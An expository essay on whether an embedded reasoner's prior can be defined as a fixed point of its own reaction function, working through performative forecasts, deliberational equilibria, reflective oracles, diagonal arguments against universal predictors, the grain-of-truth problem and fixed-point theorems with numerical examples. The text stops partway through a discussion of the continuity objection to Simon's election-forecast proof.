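# Can an embedded reasoner's prior be defined as a fixed point of its own dynamics?

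## What does it mean for a prior to be a fixed point?

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts with, before the evidence in question. Probability theory usually assumes that holding a prior doesn't change the world it describes. That assumption fails for an embedded reasoner, which is part of the world its beliefs are about. Its beliefs affect that world, and a full description of the world has to include the reasoner and its beliefs. One proposal is that the reasoner should start from probabilities that are still correct once it holds them. Such a prior is a fixed point, which is an input that a map sends to itself. The idea appears in decision theory, game theory, logic and the theory of computation, often under different names.

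An early version of the problem appeared in 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because a forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two everyday examples in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of such effects. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road draws drivers onto that road and fills it. The effect varies in strength. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), on prediction markets, predicts that a published price will be self-fulfilling mainly where it has no dominant rival signal, such as polls or expert consensus. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect the outcome,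 from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true.

By contrast, some reasoners are wholly outside their world. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of Alexei, who plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. He can hold the entire game in his head and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, is also outside the worlds it reasons about. It weighs every computable environment, but it is itself uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any of them. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she reasons about. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, and her choice is one of the facts about it. *Embedded Agency* says of this situation that "because the map is in the world, different maps create different worlds."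 Emmy is like someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road so as to disprove it.

The public forecaster is in a milder version of Emmy's situation because it affects the world only through its announcement, which makes the example easy to work through with numbers.

### The reaction function

Let p be a probability that the reasoner might hold for a single event. The reaction function f maps p to the probability that would be correct if the reasoner held p. A fixed point is a p for which f(p) = p, and such a belief is self-consistent. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) uses the term "reaction function"; Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it a response function. With more than two outcomes, p and f(p) become whole probability distributions, and the definition is the same.

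The reasoner need not be sure how the world will respond. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) includes that uncertainty in f. If the response g(p, X) depends on an unknown factor X, then f(p) is the average of g(p, X), weighted by the reasoner's probabilities for X.

Now suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. If a forecaster announces 0.2, the correct probability becomes 0.3. Changing the announcement to 0.3 does not help, because the correct probability then becomes 0.35. Announcing 0.8 is also wrong, because it makes 0.6 correct. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p gives p = 0.4, the only probability that is still correct after it is announced. Any other announcement differs from the probability it makes correct by half its distance from 0.4.

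This function belongs to a family in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q, where q is the probability the event would have had without any forecast and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the event's probability moves from q towards the forecast. Setting α = 0.5 and q = 0.4 gives the example above. The fixed point is q whenever α is below 1, which might suggest that self-consistency is only an indirect way to recover the private estimate.

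A self-consistent forecast generally differs from the forecast that would be correct if kept private. The same paper has another model in which extreme forecasts push the event's probability back towards even odds, as when supporters of a near-certain winner stay at home on election day. With q = 0.8, the formula is f(p) = 0.8 − 1.2(p − 0.5)². A forecast of 0.8 is correct if nobody hears it, but announcing it lowers the true probability to about 0.69. The self-consistent forecast is about 0.73.

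The self-consistent prior generalises the ordinary prior, which is the case where f is constant. If the event has probability 0.4 whatever the reasoner believes, then f(p) = 0.4 for every p, and 0.4 is the only fixed point. *FixDT*, an essay on a decision theory built from fixed points, describes a normal prior this way.

The fixed-point equation does not produce knowledge from nothing. A constant function with the value 0.9 has 0.9 as its fixed point, whether or not 0.9 is accurate. Whatever the reasoner knows about the world must already be in f. *FixDT* accepts this and treats f itself as the agent's belief about what happens if the agent believes p. The essay also offers a more concrete reading, in which f is a calibration curve. Suppose events that someone rates at 90% happen 80% of the time. The usual advice is to say 80% instead, but if the 80% frequency was partly a reaction to the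 90% forecast, saying 80% might change the frequency to 70% or 100%.

### Three processes called dynamics

In the forecasting examples, the dynamics are the world's response to a belief. People read the forecast, act on it, and so change the event. "Dynamics" also covers deliberation about one's own act, where the belief changes because the agent keeps calculating, even if nobody else learns of it.

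The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed the best-known model of deliberation, which *Dynamic Deliberation* (Harper 1993) explains and criticises. Skyrms represents an agent's state of indecision as a probability for each available act. At each stage, the agent computes the expected utility of every act and shifts probability towards those whose expected utility is above the current average. A state that further deliberation does not change is a deliberational equilibrium, or fixed point of the deliberation.

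In one of Harper's examples, Row can comply or defy, and Column can back down or be aggressive. Row gets 0.5 by complying, whatever Column does. If Row defies, Row gets 1 if Column backs down and 0 if Column is aggressive. Column gets 1 from either act if Row complies, but if Row defies, Column gets 0.5 by backing down and 0 by being aggressive. Both players start with even probabilities, so Column's expected payoff is 0.75 for backing down and 0.5 for aggression, an average of 0.625. Harper's rule multiplies each act's probability by its expected payoff divided by the average, so the probability of backing down rises to 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.625 = 0.6. Defying now has a higher expected payoff for Row than complying, and its probability rises to 0.545 at the next stage. After six stages, the probability that Row defies is 0.895 and the probability that Column backs down is 0.982. The process ends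 with Row defying and Column backing down.

That end point is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies (one per player) in which each is a best response to the others. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes it as a fixed point of best response. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one, though some games have one only if the players randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each player has to choose each move with probability one third. Harper reports Skyrms's result that deliberators who know one another's starting points and rules are all at a deliberational equilibrium exactly when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

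An agent's deliberation can also become stable without producing a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a man who has an appointment with Death at midnight and can spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo. Death predicts well, so whichever city the man settles on, he gets evidence that the other is safer. If Death's location tracks the man's inclination exactly, and the man cares only about escaping, his deliberation is stable only when he is equally inclined toward both cities.

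Some philosophers would reject this use of the word "belief". Isaac Levi holds that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent still deciding whether to perform an act assigns it no probability. James Joyce disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports Joyce on this point, but adds that betting odds are a poor way to measure such probabilities. A bet on one's own act can alter the act, as a thermometer can alter the temperature of the liquid it is in. If Levi is right, a deliberating agent has no prior over its acts for a fixed-point condition to constrain.

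The remaining use of "dynamics" is the most abstract and requires some terms from computability theory. A Turing machine is an idealised computer, a finite list of instructions operating on an unlimited tape. If the machine is given random bits, its outputs have probabilities, so it can serve as a hypothesis about what comes next in a sequence. Some Turing machines run forever without producing an answer, and no Turing machine can determine in every case which ones do.

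An oracle is an outside source of answers to questions like that one, and an oracle machine is a program that can query it. Oracles ordinarily form a hierarchy in which each answers questions about weaker machines but not about machines of its own type.

Suppose a prior assigns weight to oracle machines, and the oracle answers questions about the probabilities in that same prior. The machines' outputs depend on the oracle's answers, the prior depends on the machines' outputs, and the correct answers depend on the prior. A fixed point here is a set of answers that is correct when the machines use it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced this kind of self-referential oracle and suggested that it could model a predictor embedded in the environment it predicts.

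In this loop, "dynamics" means only the map from candidate answers to the answers that would then be correct. No time passes, because no public reacts to an answer and deliberation does not proceed in stages.

Answers of this sort lie beyond ordinary computation, but perhaps only slightly. A quantity is limit-computable if some program can produce guesses that converge to it, though we never know how close the current guess is. Whether a given machine halts is limit-computable because a program can guess "no" while the machine runs and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess is eventually right, but while it remains "no", nobody can be sure it is final. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that some reflective oracles are limit-computable.

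### A fixed prior still learns

"Fixed" describes how a prior stands to its reaction function. It does not mean that the reasoner ignores evidence, and a self-consistent prior obeys Bayes' rule like any other:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e),

where h is a hypothesis and e the evidence. Suppose the forecaster who settled on 0.4 receives a report that is three times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. The odds go from 2:3 to 2:1, and the probability rises to two thirds. The forecaster may want to publish this new figure too. If the public would react again, the situation after the report has a reaction function of its own, and two thirds has to be a fixed point of that one before it is safe to announce.

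The standard tool for handling many hypotheses and a long run of evidence is a Bayesian mixture. It is a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, and the starting weights are the prior. After each observation, every weight is multiplied by the probability its hypothesis assigned to that observation and divided by the probability the mixture assigned to it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they observe.

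Mixtures learn because of a property called dominance. A predictor dominates a hypothesis if, for some positive constant c, it gives every data sequence at least c times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. A mixture dominates each of its members, with the member's starting weight as the constant. If the true hypothesis starts with weight 1/8, the mixture gives any sequence, however long, at least an eighth of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. In base-2 logarithms, the mixture falls behind by at most three bits over the whole sequence. This guarantee does not cover hypotheses outside the mixture, and for an embedded reasoner the true hypothesis includes the reasoner's own behaviour.

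### Three tests

Anyone who proposes to define a prior as a fixed point must address whether the fixed point exists, whether it is unique, and whether it is a suitable prior for an agent that reasons about itself.

A fixed point can fail to exist even in simple cases. *FixDT* considers a statement that is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below one half. The reaction function f is 1 for every p below one half and 0 for every other p, so no p satisfies f(p) = p. A continuous reaction function on a single probability always has a fixed point, because its graph must meet the line y = p.

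Being a fixed point defines a prior only if there is exactly one fixed point. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Any of the answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would be correct once announced. The question gives no reason to prefer one of them, but the founder's prospects depend on which one she hears. The linear example has only one fixed point because its slope is 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a reaction function has only one fixed point if it always shrinks the distance between two beliefs by at least some fixed proportion.

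Fitness, meaning whether an agent could learn from the prior and act on it, is the vaguest of the tests and probably the hardest to pass. A correct prior can still fail it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always find valid self-fulfilling predictions efficiently, but gives examples in which the predicted probabilities are exactly right and yet explain none of the variation in the outcomes. Deliberation can go wrong in a similar way. Harper describes a game in which a player who starts from even probabilities settles on an act worth 0.6, although by Harper's analysis rational players would reach an outcome worth 1 to that player. This resting point is a Nash equilibrium, and further deliberation would not move the player off it.

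## Why can a reasoner not simply list itself among its hypotheses?

A Bayesian mixture reliably learns only the hypotheses it contains, so an embedded reasoner has a reason to include a description of itself. The description is easy to write, but to use it as a hypothesis the reasoner must also derive predictions from it, which requires working out what the reasoner itself will do.

### A program that defies its own prediction

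Suppose someone has written a program called Predict. Given the source code of any program that outputs 0 or 1, Predict halts and correctly reports which. Now write another program, Contrary, that works as follows:

1. It obtains a copy of its own source code. (A result called Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that programs can do this.)
2. It runs Predict on that code.
3. It outputs 0 if Predict reports 1, and 1 if Predict reports 0.

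Predict always halts, so Contrary also halts and outputs 0 or 1. Predict should therefore predict Contrary's output correctly, but Contrary outputs the opposite of whatever Predict answers. This is true however Predict works internally, so no such program can exist. This is called a diagonal argument. In terms of reaction functions, Contrary sends the prediction 0 to the outcome 1 and the prediction 1 to the outcome 0, so neither prediction is a fixed point.

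The natural way to write Predict is to have it run the code it receives and wait for the output. Given Contrary, this version never gives an answer, right or wrong, because it runs Contrary, which runs Predict on Contrary, which runs Contrary again, and so on forever.

### Two players who know each other's code

Ordinary competition produces the same conflict as Contrary. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player, Even, wins a dollar if the choices match, and the other, Odd, wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* considers a version in which both players are deterministic Turing machines with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code.

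If both could predict perfectly, there would have to be at least one pair of choices where neither player would switch after predicting the other's choice. Suppose both are going to play heads. Odd foresees this and plays tails instead. Even foresees that and also plays tails, so Odd goes back to heads, and then Even does too. This returns them to the first pair, and all four pairs have been ruled out.

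Even and Odd can't predict each other by simulation either. Even runs Odd's code, but that code starts by running Even's, which starts by running Odd's again, so neither program ever reaches the line where it makes a choice.

A reasoner can stop the regress by assuming that the other player reasons less deeply. Meulemans and colleagues point out that some learning algorithms for games do this implicitly. Each algorithm accounts for how its actions affect the other players' learning, but often assumes that the other players don't do the same. An algorithm that makes this assumption has a false model of any opponent running the same algorithm.

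*Reflective Oracles* quotes a passage in which the game theorist Ken Binmore imagines Turing machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before they play a game. He grants that a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, can predict an opposing machine perfectly, but says it cannot do this and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game." In this sense, Binmore considers perfect rationality an unattainable ideal.

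### Why a halting oracle does not help

The simulations fail by running forever. A halting oracle avoids this problem when the machine being predicted is an ordinary Turing machine, because it can determine whether any such machine ever halts. To predict whether a machine will output 1, the reasoner can modify it to halt exactly when the original would output 1, then query the oracle about the modified machine.

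But a player that consults a halting oracle is no longer an ordinary Turing machine. If Even and Odd both have the oracle, each faces an opponent that the oracle's answers don't cover. The argument about Contrary also applies to programs that can consult the oracle.

Contrary reverses the answer it receives, so it creates a paradox only if that answer is definite. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox by answering some questions at random. Replacing a deterministic oracle with a stronger deterministic one only recreates the paradox for programs that can consult the stronger one.

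### The best predictor is outside its own class

The same obstacle arises in prediction without a game or an opponent. A predictor takes a string of bits and gives a probability for the next bit. A universal predictor would eventually learn every pattern that a computer program could generate. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued, against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, that no computable predictor can be universal.

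Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short proof in *Solomonoff Induction*. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choosing a bit to which it gives no more than one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never learns it.

Laplace's rule of succession is easy to defeat. After n bits, k of them ones, it gives probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. Suppose each bit is the one to which the rule gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are tied. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The probability is then 1/3, so the second bit is 1. That returns it to 1/2, so the third bit is 0. It is then 2/5, so the fourth bit is 1. The sequence is the simple pattern 0101…, yet Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above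 1/2.

A cleverer predictor would notice the alternation, but it would have its own bad sequence. Legg shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a program for the bad sequence need only be a fixed amount longer than the predictor's program, so a simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. An embedded reasoner could face such a sequence in Matching Pennies, because Odd would play it if Odd had a copy of the predictor's code.

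A Bayesian mixture of all computable hypotheses exists as a mathematical object, but it cannot be computable. If it were, the sequence built against it would also be computable, so some hypothesis in the mixture would predict that sequence with certainty. Suppose this hypothesis has a starting weight of 1/1024. By dominance, the mixture must always give the sequence a probability of at least 1/1024. But the mixture gives each bit a probability of at most one half, so after eleven bits it has given the sequence at most 1/2048. This contradiction shows that the mixture, although it is the best predictor for the class of computable hypotheses, is not a member of that class.

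Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin avoided part of this difficulty by allowing as a hypothesis every program that generates bits from random input, including programs that stop producing output at some point. The probabilities of such a hypothesis may add up to less than one, and a computer can approximate them only from below. In return, a program can list the whole class, and the class has a member that dominates all the others.

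This only partly succeeds in putting the reasoner on its own list. To predict the next bit, the reasoner must divide the probability of the string with that bit added by the probability of the string so far. While both estimates are still rising, their ratio can move in either direction. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Solomonoff's prior can be approximated from below, but its predictions are only limit-computable.

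Sterkenburg uses another diagonal argument to prove that the predictions are harder to compute than the prior. Suppose that a program could approximate the predictions from below. We could then build a sequence by giving the predictor ones until the program's estimate of the probability of another 1 passes one half, then giving it a 0, and repeating. Each run of ones must end, because an endless run would be computable and the predictor would learn it. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives each 0 that ends a run a probability below one half. This happens infinitely often, which contradicts the predictor's ability to learn every computable sequence.

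Sterkenburg objects that limit-computability is not close enough to computability for practical purposes. Anyone who uses a limit-computable predictor has to decide when to stop refining the estimate and issue a forecast. If a program makes that decision, the forecasts are computable and Putnam's argument defeats them. If no program could make it, a computer could never have used the predictor. The objection seems right for a reasoner that has to be a computer program, but it has less force if the aim is only to define an ideal prior.

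A deterministic oracle does not bring the best predictor into its own hypothesis class either. Kusum (2026) states the general pattern in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. If the hypotheses can use any deterministic oracle A, the best predictor's forecasts are limit-computable with A but not computable with it. Those forecasts are computable with a stronger oracle, the Turing jump of A, which solves the halting problem for machines that use A. But if the hypotheses can use the stronger oracle too, the class grows, and the new best predictor's forecasts are not computable with that oracle.

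### The grain of truth problem

Players in a long game don't have to know one another's code at the start if they can learn from what they see. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat a game forever and update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule. Such players come to predict the play accurately if their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use. It is enough that each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight to the strategies the others are actually using.

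The difficulty is that the other players are also Bayesians, and their strategies are best responses to their own beliefs. Each player has a prior over a class of strategies and plays the strategy that maximises its expected reward under that prior. If this best response is outside the class, each player has given zero weight to what the other is doing. The grain of truth problem is to find a rich class that contains the best responses to beliefs over that class. Meulemans and colleagues pose this problem for a reasoner that also predicts itself. Its hypotheses are whole universes, and at least one of them has to contain the policy that the reasoner derives from its beliefs about all of them.

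One of the two easy answers that Wyeth and colleagues dismiss is to pick one Nash equilibrium and let each player's class contain only that player's equilibrium strategy. Every strategy is then a best response to the others, so the condition holds. But the players begin certain of what everyone will do, so they have nothing to learn, and nothing explains how they all came to expect the same equilibrium.

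The opposite answer is to admit every possible strategy. The class then certainly contains the best response, but no prior can give positive weight to every strategy in it. Even a player who sees nothing and repeatedly chooses between two actions has uncountably many deterministic strategies, one for each infinite string of bits. For each positive integer n, a prior can give a weight of 1/n or more to at most n strategies, so it can give positive weight to only countably many in total and must give zero to almost every strategy.

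Kalai and Lehrer gave an example between these extremes, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), each player gets 3/4 per round if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The class consists of grim-trigger strategies, which cooperate until a set round, or until either player defects, and then defect forever. It also includes a grim-trigger strategy with no set round, which never defects first.

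Suppose a player is sure that the opponent's strategy will turn to defection in round 10. The player's payoffs depend on when the player defects first:

| Player's first defection | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Each later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 8 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Round 9 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Round 10 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Round 11 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Defecting one round before the opponent is best, unless the player values each round less than a third as much as the one before. This best response is itself a grim-trigger strategy whose set round is 9.

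The same holds for any prior over the class. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the only sensible reply is to defect too. Before that, the player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first. The prior affects this choice, but the class already contains a strategy for every possible choice. Two such players either cooperate forever or defect forever from some round on.

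Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that adding tit-for-tat to the strategies in this example destroys the property. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a very patient player is 90% sure of facing the grim trigger set for round 10, and otherwise expects tit-for-tat. The player does best to cooperate through round 9, defect in round 10 and see what the opponent did in that round. If the opponent also defected, the player should go on defecting. If the opponent cooperated, it must be playing tit-for-tat, and the player can restore cooperation by accepting a payoff of 0 in round 11. This plan is neither a grim trigger nor tit-for-tat, and adding it to the class would give the players another strategy to respond to. Leike and colleagues call the failure typical, because a Bayesian agent usually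 has to be more powerful than its environment.

The most natural rich class, the strategies that a Turing machine can carry out, also fails. In *Non-computable Strategies and Discounted Repeated Games* (1996), Nachbar and Zame proved that in many repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response. No program can play optimally against such a strategy, even if the player knows exactly which program the opponent is running. Finite automata are much weaker machines with a fixed amount of memory, but every strategy that an automaton can play has a best response that an automaton can play. Nachbar and Zame point out, however, that there may be no automaton able to find that response. Nachbar, and separately Foster and Young, later proved broader impossibility theorems about rational players who try to learn one another's strategies.

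## When must a self-consistent belief exist?

Contrary defeats any predictor that has to answer 0 or 1. A predictor that can answer with a probability has many more possible answers. In 1954, three economists used these extra answers to rebut an old argument against public forecasting.

The argument, which goes back to Morgenstern, was a regress. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) describes how a forecaster tries to allow for the public's reaction, but the public reacts to the adjusted forecast too and makes it false again, and so on endlessly. Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that led Oedipus's parents to abandon him and so helped fulfill it.

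Grunberg and Modigliani looked for a self-consistent forecast of prices, and Herbert Simon looked for a self-consistent forecast of elections. An election forecast can help the front-runner (a bandwagon effect) or the opponent (an underdog effect).

Suppose farmers who expect a high price plant more and so push the price down. If they expect a price of x, the price turns out to be 9 − 0.8x. Without a forecast, they would expect 4 and the price would be 5.8. If a forecaster published 5.8 and the farmers believed it, the price would be 4.36. If the forecaster published 4.36 instead, the price would be about 5.51. A forecast of 5 would be correct, because it would lead to a price of 5.

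The successive corrections in this example converge to 5. The philosopher Roger Buck thought that Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem relied on this kind of convergence, with the forecaster eventually catching up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake. If f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 0.3 makes 0.7 correct and vice versa, so the corrections alternate forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 is correct.

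### The proof for a single probability

Let f be a continuous reaction function, so that a small enough change in the belief p makes only a small change in f(p). Define g(p) = f(p) − p, the gap between the correct probability and the belief. Then:

- g(0) = f(0), which is at least 0, because f(0) is a probability.
- g(1) = f(1) − 1, which is at most 0, because f(1) is at most 1.
- g is continuous, because f is.

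By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere in between. Where f(p) − p equals zero, f(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's version of the argument as a drawing exercise. Any line drawn from the left side of a square to the right side, without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, must touch the diagonal.

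### Brouwer's theorem

With three possible outcomes, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. The possible beliefs form a triangle, with certainty of one outcome at each corner. The drawing argument no longer works, but Brouwer's theorem can replace it: every continuous map from a nonempty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. In finite dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary, and convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes is compact and convex, so f has a fixed point if it is continuous.

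One proof for the triangle uses a counting result, Sperner's lemma. Label each belief with an outcome that has positive probability under that belief and whose probability f does not raise. One always exists, because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after f acts, so f cannot raise all the positive ones. Cut the triangle into many small triangles. Each corner of the big triangle must have its own outcome's label, and a belief on an edge cannot have the label of the outcome it rules out. Sperner's lemma then guarantees a small triangle with three different labels at its corners. Finer and finer cuts give smaller and smaller triangles of this kind, and because the big triangle is compact, some sequence of them converges to a single belief. Since f is continuous, it raises none of the three probabilities at that belief. They still add up to 1, so f leaves them all unchanged.

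A self-consistent prior may not exist if the set of allowed beliefs excludes its boundary. Suppose an event is always half as likely as the reasoner believes, so f(p) = p/2. The only fixed point is 0. But a common requirement for priors is that they never assign zero to anything possible, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. This requirement excludes 0, so no allowed belief is self-consistent.

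Convexity can fail if a forecaster refuses to sound undecided. Suppose the forecaster publishes only probabilities of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, and f(p) = 1 − p. Publishing a forecast in either range makes a forecast in the other range correct. The only fixed point, 0.5, is in the gap between the two ranges.

### A jump with no fixed point

If the reaction function is not continuous, a self-consistent belief may not exist. *FixDT* gives the example of a statement that is true exactly when the agent assigns it a probability below one half. Its reaction function drops from 1 to 0 at one half. The gap g(p) is more than one half just before the drop and exactly minus one half at the drop, so it changes sign without ever being zero.

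A jump in f doesn't always remove every fixed point. If f is 0 below one half and 1 from one half up, both 0 and 1 are fixed points. For a single probability, jumps can remove every fixed point only if at least one is downward, meaning that a slightly more confident belief makes the event much less likely.

*FixDT* suggests requiring f to be continuous anyway, because the agent may have an imprecise view of its own effects. For instance, the agent might think that f falls in a straight line from 1 at p = 0.4 to 0 at p = 0.5, which gives a fixed point of 5/11, or about 0.455. If the fall starts at 0.49 instead, the fixed point is about 0.495. Either belief is consistent with the agent's model of itself, but the statement is still true in both cases, because 0.455 and 0.495 are below one half. Continuity guarantees a fixed point of the agent's model, which may not be a fixed point of the world.

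### Kakutani's theorem

Kakutani's theorem (1941) applies to maps that assign a set of values to each point. *Hartman-Stampacchia theorem, Gale-Nikaido-Debreu lemma, and Brouwer and Kakutani fixed-point theorems* (2026) states it in a form equivalent to the following. Let C be a nonempty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space, and let F assign to each point of C a nonempty, convex subset of C. If the graph of F is closed, some point p belongs to F(p).

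A closed graph contains all its limits. If beliefs p₁, p₂, … approach p, and values chosen from F(p₁), F(p₂), … approach v, then v must belong to F(p).

To repair the jump, let F(p) contain only 1 for p below ½ and only 0 for p above ½, and let F(½) be the interval from 0 to 1. The graph now has a vertical line where the gap was, and the diagonal crosses it at ½. Since ½ belongs to F(½), it is a fixed point.

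F(½) must be the whole interval. The value is 1 at 0.49, 0.499 and so on, so a closed graph requires F(½) to contain 1. It must also contain 0, because the value is 0 just above ½. Convexity then requires everything in between. If F(½) contained only 0 and 1, the graph would be closed, but there would still be no fixed point.

The theorem's proof resembles the blurring in *FixDT*. It replaces F with increasingly close continuous approximations, uses Brouwer's theorem to find a fixed point of each, and shows that these accumulate at a fixed point of F. For the jump, the approximations could be straight lines like the two above, whose fixed points, 0.455, 0.495 and so on, approach one half.

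The repair changes the problem, though. A fixed point in Kakutani's sense is a belief that is among the permitted values, but the belief is correct only if the world produces that value. In the original example, an agent that believes ½ is wrong, because the statement is then false. For ½ to be correct, the statement would have to be true half the time when the belief is exactly ½. With a threshold of 0.3, it would have to be true 30% of the time at the threshold. The repair therefore assumes that something in the world randomises at the threshold, with a probability equal to the threshold.

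Game theory makes a similar assumption. In Matching Pennies, if Odd is equally likely to choose heads or tails, Even does equally well with either, so every probability of heads is a best response for Even. Nash could apply Kakutani's theorem to games because sets of best responses are convex. In the equilibrium Even chooses heads exactly half the time, but would do equally well against Odd's strategy by choosing heads with probability 0.9. Reflective oracles meet the convexity requirement by definition, because the oracle randomises.

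A forecaster can also randomise the announcement instead of relying on the world to randomise the event. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves, without assuming continuity, that a randomising forecaster can pass a chosen collection of statistical tests. For the jump, the forecaster could toss a coin and announce either 0.49 or 0.51. The event then happens half the time, and the average forecast is 0.5. A test that treats 0.49 and 0.51 almost alike detects almost no error. But the event always happens after an announcement of 0.49 and never after 0.51, so each announcement is badly wrong. This seems a poor substitute for a fixed point for an embedded reasoner that needs one belief to act on.

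### Infinitely many hypotheses

Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to a prior over programs, because such a prior has infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose a reasoner has to predict which positive whole number a rival will name. The rival reads the reasoner's probabilities, draws a number at random from them, and names the next number up. If the reasoner gives the numbers 1, 2, 3, … the probabilities w₁, w₂, w₃, …, the correct probabilities are 0, w₁, w₂, ….

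This map is continuous and the set of probability distributions is convex, but the map has no fixed point. A fixed point would need w₁ = 0, then w₂ = w₁ = 0, and so on, so the probabilities could not add up to 1.

If the rival could not go above 100, and named 100 whenever the draw was 100, certainty of 100 would be self-consistent. The infinite list has no last number, so a reasoner who starts out certain of 1 and keeps correcting the belief becomes certain of 2, then of 3, and so on without end. The probability of each number eventually becomes 0 and stays there. The beliefs therefore approach a list of zeros, which is not a probability distribution, so the set of distributions is not compact.

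We can make the set compact by allowing the probabilities to add up to less than 1. The list of zeros is then a legitimate belief and a fixed point of the map. It is useless as a prior, because a reasoner who gives zero to every hypothesis can't learn any of them. Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of these", also produces a fixed point, but that fixed point puts all the probability on the catch-all.

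The 1952 theorem named after Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extends Kakutani's theorem to infinite dimensions. *A General Fixed-Point Theorem for Correspondences* (2025) lists its conditions. The beliefs must form a nonempty, compact, convex subset of a Hausdorff locally convex space, which is roughly a vector space, possibly of infinite dimension, where limits are unique and every point has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods. As in Kakutani's theorem, the map must assign each belief a nonempty convex set and have a closed graph. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) states the stronger conclusion that the set of fixed points is compact as well as nonempty.

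The theorem applies to a reasoner that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language. If we list the sentences and count two assignments of probabilities as close when they nearly agree on a long initial part of the list, the set of all assignments is compact. It stays compact if we require the probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1, because that rule concerns only two numbers at a time and so still holds in the limit. The same is true of priors over infinite sequences of bits, where the rule concerns three numbers: the probability of each finite string must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit extensions. But a rule about infinitely many numbers at once can fail in the limit. For example, the weights of all the hypotheses on an infinite list may no longer add up to 1.

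This notion of closeness also makes continuity harder to satisfy. For any chosen accuracy, finitely many of the probabilities must be enough to predict a continuous reaction that accurately. A rival who responds to the highest probability on the list does not meet this condition, because that probability might be arbitrarily far down.

### The dispute over continuous voters

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert argued that Simon's proof had no right to use continuous variables, and he doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in the world. He also thought the proof redundant, because experience had already shown that public election forecasts can come true. Aubert (1984), in *Spurious Mathematical Modelling*, extended the complaint to the social sciences, where he thought the prestige of mathematics encouraged its misuse. Simon defended his proof in a reply to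 Aubert and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow repeated the objection about continuity, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices", in a letter answering the economist Steven Durlauf, who had written that this objection missed the point.

Strictly speaking, Aubert and Barrow are right about vote counts. Votes come in whole numbers, so if the number of votes depends on the forecast at all, it has to jump. A continuous function would have to pass through the fractional values in between.

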